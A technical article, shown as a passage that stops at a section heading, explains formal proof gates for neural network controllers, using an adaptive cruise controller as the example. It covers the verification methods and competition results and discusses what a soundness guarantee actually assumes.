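# Formal proof as a safety gate for neural controllers: soundness, wrongful rejection and cost

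## What a proof gate is and the two errors it can make

A proof gate is a rule for deciding whether a control policy, often a neural network, may be used. An engineer states mathematically what the system must never do, a program tries to prove that the system never does it, and the policy runs only if the proof succeeds. Engineers have long used such proofs in software and circuit design. Neural networks are harder to prove things about because their behaviour comes from training rather than written instructions, and is encoded in numerical weights that no reader can follow.

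Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that good results from testing a policy, rather than proving it safe, are not enough of a guarantee in driving, robotics and power systems. A survey by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, gives two reasons for this concern: learned policies perform poorly in situations unlike those they were trained on, and deliberately misleading inputs can make them fail.

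The policy (or controller) is the function that turns what a system senses into what it does. The policy and the physical system form a closed loop, because each action changes the system's state and the new state affects the next action. In the notation of Li and colleagues, x is the state, u = π(x) is the policy's action, and f(x, u) is the next state given by the physics. Substituting π(x) for u gives a single map from each state to the next, g(x) = f(x, π(x)). Safety is a property of g, not of the network π alone, since a command to hold speed is harmless with 80 metres of clear road ahead and dangerous with 20.

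### The cruise controller

An adaptive cruise controller will serve as the example throughout. It comes from the neural network controller category of ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition for verification tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the category's twelve benchmark problems. In this one, a car travels at a set speed of 30 m/s (108 km/h) and must keep its distance from the car in front. The policy is a small network of five layers with 20 neurons each. Every 0.1 seconds it takes in the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed, and outputs one number, the commanded acceleration. In the physics model, each car's acceleration a follows its command c with a short lag and a little air drag: a′ = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v², where v is the car's speed.

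The specification is the written safety property, together with the starting states and disturbances for which it must hold. Here the disturbance is that the lead car suddenly brakes, with a command of −2. For the next 5 seconds the gap D must satisfy

D ≥ 10 + 1.4 · v

with D in metres and v the following car's own speed in metres per second. At 30 m/s the required gap is 10 + 42 = 52 metres; at 20 m/s it is 38, so slowing down also relaxes the requirement. Specifications often take the form of temporal logic, a notation for statements about time that Manganaris and colleagues explain at length. In that notation the rule reads □[0,5] (D − 1.4v ≥ 10), where the box means "always, between 0 and 5 seconds from now".

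The specification's operating domain is the set of situations it covers. The lead car starts between 90 and 110 metres along the road at 32 to 32.2 m/s, the following car starts between 10 and 11 metres along at 30 to 30.2 m/s, and neither is accelerating. The starting gap is therefore between 79 and 100 metres. These ranges contain infinitely many starting states, and a proof has to cover every one of them. The proof does not apply to a following car that starts at 35 m/s or a lead car that brakes harder.

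From here on, "safe" means "meets the specification". Suppose a policy in the example ignored the lead car's braking and held 30.2 m/s. Under the benchmark's equations, the gap would shrink by about 12 metres over the 5 seconds. From the smallest starting gap, that leaves 67 metres, well above the required 52, so the policy is safe in this sense. But if the lead car kept braking, the same policy would break the distance rule less than two seconds after the period ended.

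### Three verdicts and one rule

The verifier is the program that attempts the proof. It returns one of three verdicts, called "proved", "violated" and "unknown" here, though labels vary between tools. "Proved" means that the specification holds for every starting state and disturbance it covers. "Violated" normally comes with a counterexample, a particular starting state from which the closed loop violates the specification. "Unknown" means that the verifier ran out of time or that its estimate of what the system might do was too loose to show whether the specification holds.

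All four tools in the 2026 competition proved the cruise controller safe, in times from 0.12 to 3.2 seconds. (The fastest, immrax, models the network as reacting continuously instead of every 0.1 seconds, so strictly it proved safety for a slightly different loop.) Results differed more on other benchmarks, such as a quadrotor, a small drone with twelve state variables that has to reach a narrow band of altitude and stay in it. CORA proved this in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes. JuliaReach returned "unknown", although its developers' simulations suggested that the controller was correct, and it could prove the property only for a much smaller set of starting states. Because the network and the specification were the same each time, an "unknown" mainly reflects how well the verifier suits the policy, and is very little evidence about whether the policy is dangerous.

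The gate accepts a candidate when the verdict is "proved" and refuses it when the verdict is "violated" or "unknown". Refusing on "unknown" makes it a proof gate, because a candidate is then accepted only if it has been proved safe. A gate that accepted unknowns would refuse only candidates with a known failure.

### Soundness, completeness and the error rates

The mistakes a gate can make depend on whether its verifier is sound and whether it is complete. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every claim it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true claim as true.

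Soundness is relative to the mathematical model that the verifier analyses. In the competition's single pendulum problem, the controller must bring a rod upright. Three tools proved the specification and immrax found a violation, because immrax again modelled continuous feedback and the others modelled a controller that acts at intervals. Both results can be correct for their own model, but at most one of the models describes the physical pendulum.

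A complete verifier can prove every true property given enough time, but a gate has a deadline, so in practice the verifier still returns "unknown" for some properties. Definitions of completeness also differ. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) requires a complete solver never to return "unknown" and never to report a violation that does not exist, an error solvers are prone to when they reason about a set larger than the true set of outputs. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) instead counts spurious counterexamples as a failure of soundness. The gate refuses the policy whether the verifier returns "unknown" or a spurious counterexample, but the distinction matters to an engineer who wants to repair the policy.

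Four outcomes are possible for any candidate:

| | Gate accepts | Gate refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy is safe** | correct acceptance | false rejection |
| **Policy is unsafe** | false acceptance | correct rejection |

Each error rate is a conditional probability, which one reads along a row of the table:

- false acceptance rate = P(gate accepts | policy is unsafe)
- false rejection rate = P(gate refuses | policy is safe)

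A sound verifier has a false acceptance rate of zero with respect to the model it checks, and a complete verifier has a false rejection rate of zero if given unlimited time.

The denominators of the two error rates are easy to get wrong. Suppose an engineering team submits 1,000 candidate policies, 900 safe and 100 unsafe, and the gate accepts 300 of the safe ones and none of the unsafe ones. The false acceptance rate is 0 out of 100, and the false rejection rate is 600 out of 900, or 67 per cent. Dividing the 600 by all 700 rejected policies instead gives 86 per cent, which is the share of rejected policies that are safe. That share would fall if the team submitted more unsafe candidates, even if the gate stayed the same.

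### Why "false positive" is a treacherous term

Much of the literature calls these errors "false positives" and "false negatives", but which name refers to which error varies between papers. In *FAME* (2026), a method for explaining network decisions, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues describe soundness as "No False Positives". A positive there is a certified property, so a false positive is a false acceptance. In *Towards security defect prediction with AI* (2018), which concerns bugs in C programs, a sound analysis "yields no false negatives", because a positive is a reported error. *Static Code Analysis with CodeChecker* (2024) follows the same convention. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses both conventions in a single list, where a safe case that the verifier accepts is a "true positive" and a false alarm about a safe case is a "false positive".

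Bertrand Meyer, a software engineer writing in Communications of the ACM, attributes the confusion to differences in point of view. If a program analyser wrongly concludes that some piece of code can never run, a style checker raises a false alarm and is incomplete, but a compiler that deletes unreachable code removes something the program needs and is unsound. The word "sound" can also reverse its meaning. Smaragdakis (2016), in the abstract of a conference talk, notes that a sound dynamic analysis (one that observes a program as it runs) typically warns only of true bugs, while a sound static analysis catches all of them. Meyer advises dropping "positive" and "negative" altogether for this kind of work. "False acceptance" and "false rejection" describe what the gate did, so they need no convention about what counts as a positive.

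### Other safeguards that resemble a proof gate

A test gate simulates the closed loop from a sample of starting states and accepts the policy if no run breaks the specification. Unlike a proof gate, it never rejects a safe policy, because a safe policy has no failing runs, but it accepts an unsafe one whenever the sample misses its failures. Szász and colleagues therefore class the search for counterexamples as complete but not sound, provided the search runs the network exactly as its users will. In the competition's double pendulum benchmark, CROWN-Reach showed that one controller was unsafe by simulating it from the corner of the starting box where all four state variables take their largest values. A test gate rejects such a policy only if one of its runs starts somewhere the policy fails, and any finite number of runs leaves most of the box untried.

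Several proof tools also use simulation. They include a falsifier, which searches for a run that breaks the specification, because one such run is enough to show, with little computation, that the specification doesn't hold. CORA simulates random runs before it attempts a proof. If one of them fails, it recomputes that run with rigorous bounds before reporting a violation, because ordinary simulation has numerical errors.

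A learned classifier is trained on policies that people have labelled safe or unsafe, and it predicts the label of a new policy. It can accept an unsafe policy or reject a safe one, and its prediction comes without an argument that others could check. A run-time filter works while the car is driving and replaces individual acceleration commands that would lead to trouble, rather than evaluating the policy as a whole.

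### The gate that refuses everything

A gate can easily achieve a false acceptance rate of zero by refusing every candidate. Its verifier is even technically sound, because it never returns "proved" and so never does so wrongly. Meyer gives the example of a bank that prevents card fraud by declining every transaction. Such a gate has a false rejection rate of 100 per cent, because it also rejects every good cruise controller.

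A gate that ignores the policy and accepts at random with probability p has a false acceptance rate of p and a false rejection rate of 1 − p, which add up to 1. Refusing every policy is the case where p = 0. A gate separates safe policies from unsafe ones only to the extent that its two error rates add up to less than 1, so a gate with a false acceptance rate of zero can improve only by lowering its false rejection rate. In the invented batch above, the gate's only improvement over refusing everything was that it accepted 300 safe policies.

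Meyer writes that, in principle, a false alarm does far less damage than a missed error, and a tool that must sacrifice something should sacrifice completeness. In his experience with program analysers, however, "false alarms kill an analyzer", because programmers stop using a tool when they have to search for useful warnings among many irrelevant ones. Users could easily stop using a proof gate too if it rejected most good controllers.

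## How a verifier proves a neural controller safe

Manganaris and colleagues explain that model checking, the classical method for verifying software and circuits, explores every possible execution of a discrete model. That is impossible for the cruise controller, whose speeds and distances are real numbers, so a verifier has to work with sets of states. It takes a box of inputs, computes a region guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce from that box, and checks that no point in the region violates the specification. The region is usually an over-approximation, which means it also contains outputs that never occur. If the whole region satisfies the specification, so do the true outputs. When part of the region violates it, that part may contain only outputs that never occur, so the verifier must compute a tighter region or return "unknown".

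Most methods for the closed loop contain a method for bounding the network, so it makes sense to start with the network alone.

### Interval bounds and linear relaxation

Each layer of a network forms weighted sums of its inputs and passes each sum through an activation function. The most common is the ReLU, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Tracking a set of inputs through the weighted sums is fairly easy, and most of the difficulty comes from the ReLU's bend at zero.

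Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons, and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

and suppose that the specification is y ≤ 1.5. This network computes the absolute value of x, so y never exceeds 1 and the property is true. The verifier has to establish this from the weights.

Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, computes a lower and an upper limit for the result of each operation. Since x and −x both lie in [−1, 1], ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) both lie in [0, 1]. Adding the two upper limits gives y ≤ 2, which is too weak, so the attempt fails. The bound is loose because the calculation ignores that both neurons receive the same x. ReLU(x) reaches 1 only at x = 1, where ReLU(−x) is 0.

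Linear relaxation keeps that connection by bounding each neuron with a straight line in x instead of a fixed number. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(x) never rises above the line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), and the mirror image holds for the other neuron:

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2

ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

When the verifier adds these, x cancels and y ≤ 1 remains. That proves the property.

In general, if a neuron's input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l). For the lower line, any αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 will do, and a good verifier tunes α to get the tightest final bound. An algorithm called CROWN starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each neuron by its line until only the network's own inputs are left. Li and colleagues write the property as F(x) > 0 for every x in a box, and the backward pass yields a bound of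 the form

F(x) ≥ a · x + b

The right-hand side is smallest when each input with a positive coefficient is at the lower end of its range and each input with a negative coefficient is at the upper end. If this minimum is above zero, the property holds. In the example, F is 1.5 − y and all the coefficients cancel, so the minimum is b, which is 0.5.

The same method works for sines, products and other smooth functions, because two lines can bound them as well. Li and colleagues rightly emphasize this, because their verifier, α,β-CROWN, accepts any expression that breaks down into elementary operations, so an engineer can give it the policy, the physics and a safety condition as one large formula.

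Interval bounds and linear relaxation are sound but not complete. Suppose a network computes the absolute value of x with one pair of neurons, computes it again with another pair, and subtracts the two results. The output is always 0, but linear relaxation can prove only that it is at most 1, because at best it bounds one pair by 1 from above and the other by 0 from below. A verifier with no further method would return "unknown" for the true claim that the output never exceeds 0.5.

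### Branch and bound

A verifier can fix this by splitting the problem into smaller ones. In the first example, it can split the input range at x = 0. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is 0 because its input is never positive, and ReLU(x) is at most 1, so interval arithmetic is enough to prove y ≤ 1. The same argument works for x between −1 and 0 with the two terms swapped, so the property holds over the whole range. The same split also works for the subtracting network, because every neuron is linear on each side of 0 and the linear bound is exactly 0.

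A branch-and-bound verifier repeats this systematically. It first bounds the property on the full box and stops if the bound proves it. Otherwise, it splits the box and bounds each part, discarding the parts where the bound succeeds and splitting the rest again. The lines fit more closely as the parts shrink. The verifier also tests individual points in the remaining parts for real violations. According to Li and colleagues, a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at once, which is largely why this approach has overtaken older ones.

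The verifier can also split the problem at a neuron, treating positive and negative inputs to that neuron as separate cases. This helps when the network's input is an image with thousands of pixels, because halving one pixel's range achieves very little. In each case the neuron's output is a linear function of its input. A ReLU network has finitely many combinations of these cases, and once the verifier has fixed the case for every neuron, the whole network is linear and the verifier can compute an exact answer. Branch and bound over neurons is therefore complete for ReLU networks. Splitting only the input ranges is slightly weaker, because it finishes when the property holds with some margin but may never finish when the true maximum exactly equals the limit.

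### Exact encodings

One can also skip the approximation and hand the network to a general-purpose solver as a system of constraints. An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") decides whether any numbers satisfy a logical combination of equations and inequalities. For such a solver, a ReLU with input z and output r is the statement

(z ≥ 0 and r = z) or (z < 0 and r = 0)

The engineer adds the input range and the negation of the property, here y > 1.5, and asks the verifier for a solution. Any solution is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds.

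A mixed-integer programming solver needs the same information in linear form. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, a variable s that can only be 0 or 1 does the job:

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ u·s, r ≤ z − l·(1 − s)

Setting s to 1 forces r = z, and setting it to 0 forces r = 0. The solver then maximises y, and for the two-neuron example it finds a maximum of 1.

Both encodings are sound and complete for ReLU networks, provided that the solver computes exactly, but the number of possible cases doubles with each neuron. If all 100 neurons of the cruise controller are ReLUs, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, about 10³⁰. Solvers rule out most of them in bulk, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case, and there is good reason to doubt that one exists. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*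 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why. Its designer, Edoardo Manino, translated random 3-SAT problems, a notoriously hard type of logic puzzle, into ReLU networks with one hidden layer. A verifier that could always reach a verdict on such networks quickly could also solve the puzzles quickly.

Li and colleagues also object that these solvers gain little from graphics processors and that the integer encodings suit only fairly shallow, piecewise-linear networks. In practice, verifiers combine the approaches. For example, α,β-CROWN computes tight bounds for small networks and then passes them to an integer-programming solver.

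### Following the closed loop step by step

The proof must also account for the physics. To show that the cruise controller keeps its distance for 5 seconds, a verifier can start from the box of allowed starting states and work out where the closed loop can be after 0.1 seconds, then after 0.2, and so on for 50 steps. At each step, it bounds the commands the network can issue from the current set of states, then computes a set that contains every motion those commands and the physics allow, including motion between commands.

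Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, give the definition for a system that moves in discrete steps. Let X₀ be the set of starting states and let Xₜ₊₁ contain every state that the system can reach in one step from Xₜ, whatever the disturbance. The system avoids a set A of unsafe states for T steps if

Xₜ ∩ A = ∅ for every t from 0 to T

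A computer can rarely represent the true Xₜ exactly, so it uses a simpler set that contains it. The shape of that set strongly affects how loose the bound is. Consider a loop in which the next state is x + u and the policy is u = −x/2, starting from x in [−1, 1]. A verifier that stores only boxes keeps the range of u, [−0.5, 0.5], but not its dependence on x, so it computes a range of [−1.5, 1.5] for the next state. The true range is [−0.5, 0.5], because u always cancels half of x. The overestimate compounds from step to step.

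Zonotopes avoid this. A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of vectors, each multiplied by its own unknown factor between −1 and 1:

c + ε₁g₁ + ε₂g₂ + … + εₖgₖ

In the example, x is ε₁ and u is −ε₁/2. Because they share the factor ε₁, their sum is ε₁/2, which gives the exact range. Weighted sums and linear physics turn a zonotope into another zonotope exactly, but a ReLU adds one factor. On [−1, 1], ReLU(x) lies between x/2 and x/2 + 1/2, so the verifier writes it as x/2 + 1/4 + ε₂/4. In the two-neuron network, doing the same for ReLU(−x) and adding the two expressions gives y between 0 and 1, so zonotopes would have proved that property too.

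A zonotope has straight edges, so nonlinear physics, such as the v² term in the cruise controller's air drag, calls for a more flexible shape. A Taylor model describes the state as a polynomial in the starting values and time, plus an interval guaranteed to contain the remaining error. The polynomial can follow the curves of the true set. CORA, which appeared in the cruise controller results, uses zonotopes for networks, and Flow*, another well-known tool, uses Taylor models.

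Akinwande and colleagues class methods that use either shape as propagation methods. The alternative is to encode the network and the physics together as one combinatorial problem for a solver, which is more precise but takes much more computation. The analysis can also run backwards from the unsafe states. The verifier computes all states from which the system might reach an unsafe state, and checks that no allowed starting state is among them. Running a set backwards through a network is harder than running it forwards, since very different inputs can produce the same output. Akinwande and colleagues combine the two directions, so a proof can succeed through either.

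Step-by-step reachability with enclosing sets is sound but incomplete, and it normally covers only a finite time. If the enclosing set at some later step lies entirely inside the starting set, the same analysis applies again from there and the guarantee extends indefinitely, but this seldom happens with cars on a motorway.

### Certificates for unlimited time

A proof without a time limit needs an argument that does not go through the steps one by one. The usual one is to find a region that contains the starting states, excludes the unsafe ones, and has no exit. A barrier certificate is a function h that marks out such a region by its sign. Ren, Xue and colleagues, in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, state three conditions, which amount to these:

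1. h(x) ≥ 0 for every starting state x
2. h(x) < 0 for every unsafe state x
3. a system that starts where h(x) ≥ 0 stays where h(x) ≥ 0

For a system that moves in discrete steps, condition 3 becomes a question about a single step: whenever h(x) ≥ 0, also h(g(x)) ≥ 0, where g is the closed-loop map. In continuous time it is enough to look at the boundary. If h is smooth and its gradient is not zero there, the condition is

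∇h(x) · ẋ ≥ 0 wherever h(x) = 0

where ẋ is the rate at which the closed loop changes the state. In words, h must not be falling at the edge of the region.

A simplified cruise controller shows how this works. Let the car in front hold a constant speed, and let the only requirement be that the cars do not collide. Write d for the gap, w for the speed at which the following car closes in, and B for a rate of braking that it can achieve. Braking at B from closing speed w uses up w²/(2B) metres, which suggests

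h = d − w²/(2B)

With w = 10 m/s and B = 5 m/s², h is positive as long as the gap exceeds 10 metres. If the policy brakes at rate b, the gap shrinks at rate w and w shrinks at rate b, so h changes at the rate w(b/B − 1). This is zero or more whenever b is at least B. The policy may take any action inside the region, so the verifier only has to prove that the network brakes at B or harder at the edge.

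For realistic systems h is harder to write down, so engineers often train a second neural network to serve as the barrier. A ReLU network has no gradient at its bends, which complicates the boundary condition. However, the network consists of flat pieces, and on each piece h(x) = a · x + b for some fixed a and b. Ren and colleagues use this to prove, under a mild assumption about the boundary, that the system cannot leave the region if and only if a · ẋ ≥ 0 at every boundary point of every piece that the boundary properly crosses. Their program finds one point where h is positive and one where it is negative, then repeatedly halves the segment between them to locate the boundary. From there it moves from piece to neighbouring piece, calling a solver on each.

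The "only if" makes their method complete for deciding whether h is a valid barrier. According to Ren and colleagues, previous methods for ReLU barriers could confirm a certificate but not refute one. But the car may still be safe when h is refuted, because some other function might be a valid barrier. Certificates are a sound but incomplete way to decide whether the closed loop is safe, and their guarantee holds for unlimited time.

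Lyapunov functions are the older relative, and their original purpose is to show that a system settles down. Let x* be the state at which it should come to rest, say a drone hovering at a fixed point. A Lyapunov function V satisfies

V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x

V(g(x)) < V(x) for every x other than x*

V behaves like a store of energy that drains at every step. It also guarantees safety if V is above c at every unsafe state, because a system that starts with V(x) ≤ c can never reach a state where V is above c. The verifier checks the inequalities only over a bounded region, so the set where V(x) ≤ c has to fit inside that region. Li and colleagues give α,β-CROWN the whole expression V(x) − V(f(x, π(x))), which combines policy, physics and certificate in one formula, and the verifier checks it by branch and bound. At x* the expression is zero and no strict inequality can hold,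 so they allow a small tolerance there.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Reachable sets depend on a good guess about a shape, and certificates depend on a good guess about a function. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability instead computes the exact boundary between safe and unsafe starting states. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) starts with a function l(x) that is positive in acceptable states and zero or negative in failure states. For the cruise controller, l could be D − 1.4v − 10, which is the number of metres by which the gap exceeds the required gap.

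The value function M(x, t) is the smallest value that l takes between time t and the final time T if the system is in state x at time t and the disturbances are as bad as they can be. If M(x, 0) is positive, the policy keeps a system that starts in x safe until T. The states where M(x, 0) is zero or negative form the "backward reachable tube". For a fixed policy, these are exactly the starting states from which some disturbance leads to failure.

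M satisfies a differential equation that one solves backwards from the end:

M(x, T) = l(x)

min { ∂M/∂t + H, l(x) − M(x, t) } = 0

H = min over disturbances d of ∇M · f(x, π(x), d)

Here f gives the rate of change of the state. At the final time, the worst margin still to come, M, equals the current margin, l(x). At earlier times, M is the smaller of l(x) and the value of M at the state where the worst disturbance pushes the system next, which the H term accounts for.

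Lin and colleagues include a perception error e, so the policy acts on x + e instead of the true state x. For a simple policy, they can find the worst d and e exactly, and the analysis also returns the disturbance that causes a failure. For a neural network, they use the methods described above. A network verifier computes the range of commands the policy could issue near x, and H takes the worst command in that range. The resulting M can be too low but not too high, so the proof remains sound, but some safe states look unsafe.

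In theory, the method is sound and complete over a finite time when H is exact, and sound but not complete when H is a bound. In practice, computers solve the equation on a grid, which introduces numerical error that a strict proof has to account for. The grid also limits how many state variables the method can handle. The cruise controller has six (position, speed and acceleration for each car), and 100 grid points along each would make 10¹² points. The taxiing aircraft that Lin and colleagues analysed has only three state variables.

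### Checking a network against a proved envelope

Control engineers worked out safe strategies for cars and aircraft long before anyone trained a network to drive. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, presents VerSAILLE, a method for reusing that work. A person first proves that a family of behaviours is safe, with no network involved. A verifier then checks that a given network always stays within that family.

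The family is a "control envelope", and the proof about it uses differential dynamic logic, a language for programs that mix computer decisions with continuous physics. In this logic, [α]P means that P holds after every possible run of the program α. Teuber and colleagues also use the simplified cruise controller with a constant-speed car in front. Their claim has the form

start → [(control; physics)*] gap > 0

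The star stands for any number of repetitions, so the claim has no time limit. The control part is deliberately loose, allowing full braking at any time, zero acceleration under one condition, and any acceleration within the car's limits under another.

The barrier arithmetic gives an example of such a condition. If the controller acts at least once every T seconds, the car may coast only if it will still have room to brake T seconds later, which requires d − wT > w²/(2B). At w = 10 m/s, B = 5 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, the car may coast if the gap is more than 11 metres and must brake otherwise. A single proof in the theorem prover KeYmaera X shows that every controller obeying the envelope avoids a collision. The proof rests on an invariant, a condition on the state that holds at the start and after every control cycle.

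Existing software turns the envelope into a formula that describes which commands are allowed in which states. What remains to prove about the network is

invariant(x) → allowed(x, π(x)) for every x

This condition doesn't involve time or differential equations. It concerns a single decision of the network, so methods that verify networks alone can check it. Teuber and colleagues prove that if a sound verifier confirms the condition, the guarantee also holds for the closed loop containing the network, for unlimited time.

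Ordinary network verifiers accept only linear conditions, and w² is not linear. A companion algorithm, Mosaic, therefore encloses each nonlinear condition between linear pieces, divides the input space to match, and sends the resulting linear queries to a standard verifier. The network is exactly linear on any region that the verifier reports may contain counterexamples, so an SMT solver can check the original nonlinear condition there with only a few variables. This check makes Mosaic complete for piecewise-linear networks.

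The largest test used networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. Each has six hidden layers of 45 ReLUs, 270 in all, and there is a separate network for each piece of previous advice. Teuber and colleagues checked eight of them for encounters with an aircraft in level flight, excluding the output "clear of conflict", as earlier work had done. They proved two safe, though for one of these the straight-line approximation produced false counterexamples that only the SMT step removed. The other six were unsafe, and the program listed every region of failure, up to 49,428 for a single network. In one case, a network recommended a descent after advising a climb, which led to a near-collision six seconds later. The same approach showed that a controller for steering an airship was unsafe in large parts of its input space, although it performed very well on average.

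VerSAILLE is sound, and its proofs cover unlimited time. Mosaic is complete only for checking whether the network stays inside the envelope. If the envelope is more cautious than the physics requires, a network can leave it without ever causing a collision and still fail the check.

### How far the tools reach

The best evidence on what network verifiers can handle comes from VNN-COMP, the yearly competition that Ladner and colleagues report on. It tests networks alone, without simulating or analysing a control loop around them. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. In 2026 the organisers ran thirteen tools on rented cloud machines of equal cost. The main track had 24 sets of instances, chosen by a vote of the participants, with 467 networks and 3,373 instances in total. Time limits were short, such as 20 seconds per instance in a set on classifying sentences and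 116 seconds in one on aircraft collision avoidance. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, which discouraged guessing. A tool that reported a violation had to supply an input that the organisers could run themselves.

These are the results of the three highest-ranked tools:

| Tool | Proved | Violated | Left unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 (58.8%) | 1,182 (35.0%) | 209 (6.2%) |
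| Vibecheck | 1,947 (57.7%) | 1,161 (34.4%) | 265 (7.9%) |
| PyRAT | 1,586 (47.0%) | 1,093 (32.4%) | 694 (20.6%) |

The 209 include one answer that the organisers judged wrong. All three tools combine branch and bound with the kinds of bounds described above. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak produced Vibecheck in two months with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code.

The overall percentages depend heavily on which problems people submitted. The sentence classifiers, tiny networks with about 4,000 parameters (adjustable weights), supply 1,080 of the 3,373 instances, and α,β-CROWN solved every one. Without them, its unsolved share rises to 9.1%. Other choices raised the unsolved share. For three of the image benchmarks, the α,β-CROWN team removed the instances that plain CROWN or a similar method could already prove. For another benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen first tried 60,000 properties on six image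 classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and α,β-CROWN left 5% undecided. He then picked 60 of them, deliberately including a surplus of hard ones, and α,β-CROWN left 37% of those unsolved in the competition.

A breakdown by problem is more informative for anyone who wants to verify a controller. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on seven of the 24 sets:

| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
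|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller (LSNC-ReLU) | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks (cersyve) | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Camera-based aircraft taxiing (LinearizeNN) | 203,000 | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Vision transformers (ViT) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
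| Large image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN settled all 338 instances in the four sets that concern control, and so did Vibecheck. Of the 209 that α,β-CROWN failed to solve, 207 involve networks that classify, interpret or generate images. PyRAT settled every collision-avoidance instance too, but it proved none of the 68 true stability properties, so success on one kind of controller is a poor predictor of success on another.

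Much of a verifier's strength on controllers comes from branching. SuperSimple, a baseline tool that Kaulen entered, searches for a counterexample and then tries linear relaxation once, without branching. It proved 54 of the 139 true properties on collision avoidance.

A secondary track of the competition included 50 instances on adaptive cruise control. α,β-CROWN proved 34 of them and reported violations in the other 16, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 violations. At least one instance therefore received contradictory answers, and the competition accepted both because it allowed for rounding errors.

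A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the properties for the table's 138-million-parameter network concern a change to a single pixel of one image. The certificate networks are thousands of times smaller, but their properties must hold everywhere in a bounded state space, as a controller's specification usually requires. Teuber and colleagues report that verifiers that examine a small neighbourhood of one input can sometimes handle hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, whereas the largest networks they had verified themselves over a full input space had 270.

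A network's architecture also affects how hard it is to verify. The competition includes only very small transformers, the design behind current language models. The α,β-CROWN team cut the number of layers and attention heads in its vision transformers because the full design was too hard to verify. Even with fewer than 80,000 parameters, the team's own tool left 77 of the 200 instances unresolved.

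## What a soundness guarantee states and what it assumes

When a tool in the competition proves the cruise controller safe, it has proved a theorem about equations. With X₀ for the starting states and f for the physics as before, let D be the set of disturbances that the engineer allows for and φ the written property. The theorem is:

for every x₀ in X₀ and every d in D, the run that π and f produce from x₀ under d satisfies φ

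There is no car in this theorem. To conclude anything about a car on a road, one has to add four claims about the world, so the full guarantee is a conditional:

- if the car starts in X₀,
- and outside events stay within D,
- and the car moves as f predicts,
- and φ expresses what people mean by safe,
- then no run is unsafe.

(The verifier's own code and arithmetic must also be correct, and they sometimes contain errors.) If any of the four claims is false, the car may still be safe, but the proof is no longer a reason to believe that it is.

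### What a proof adds to testing

The theorem covers every starting state within the cruise controller's four starting ranges. Simulating every combination of 100 values from each range would take 100 million runs and still leave the states between those values untested.

Test results also depend on how often each situation occurs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper on extending proofs to advanced AI, gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in. Its failure rate is then probably below one per million miles, if it keeps meeting the same mix of situations. The estimate may no longer hold if human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. A proof holds regardless of the mix. It covers a starting state that comes up once in a billion trips as fully as an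 everyday one, and it still holds if someone deliberately sets up the worst case within X₀ and D. Aggressive drivers would invalidate it only by doing something that D excludes.

Proofs also combine well, as Teuber and colleagues showed by joining a proof about an envelope to a proof about a network. Failure rates from tests are harder to combine. If two redundant sensors each fail at most once in 1,000 trips, both fail on the same trip at most once in a million, but only if the failures are independent, and fog may blind both at once. Proofs don't need this independence, because the conclusion of one serves as a premise of the other. The combined guarantee still depends on every remaining premise.

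### When the property omits what matters

The cruise controller's rule covers only the gap to the car in front. A policy that always braked harder than the lead car would satisfy the rule, and a verifier could prove that policy safe, even though it would stop the car on a motorway with traffic behind it.

Engineers can write a specification wrongly even when they know exactly what they want. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of an office robot that must never be in the conference room while the room is busy. The correct formula is □(busy → not inside). Their survey omits the brackets. A plain-English caption makes the intended meaning clear, but by the usual rules of precedence the box then applies only to "busy". The formula would then mean that if the room stays busy forever, the robot is not inside at the start. A robot that entered the room during every meeting would satisfy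 it, provided that the meetings eventually ended.

A verifier can't detect either mistake, since it has nothing to compare the formula with. People have to find them, for example by looking at runs that satisfy the formula and judging whether those runs are acceptable.

### When the model is wrong or the car leaves its domain

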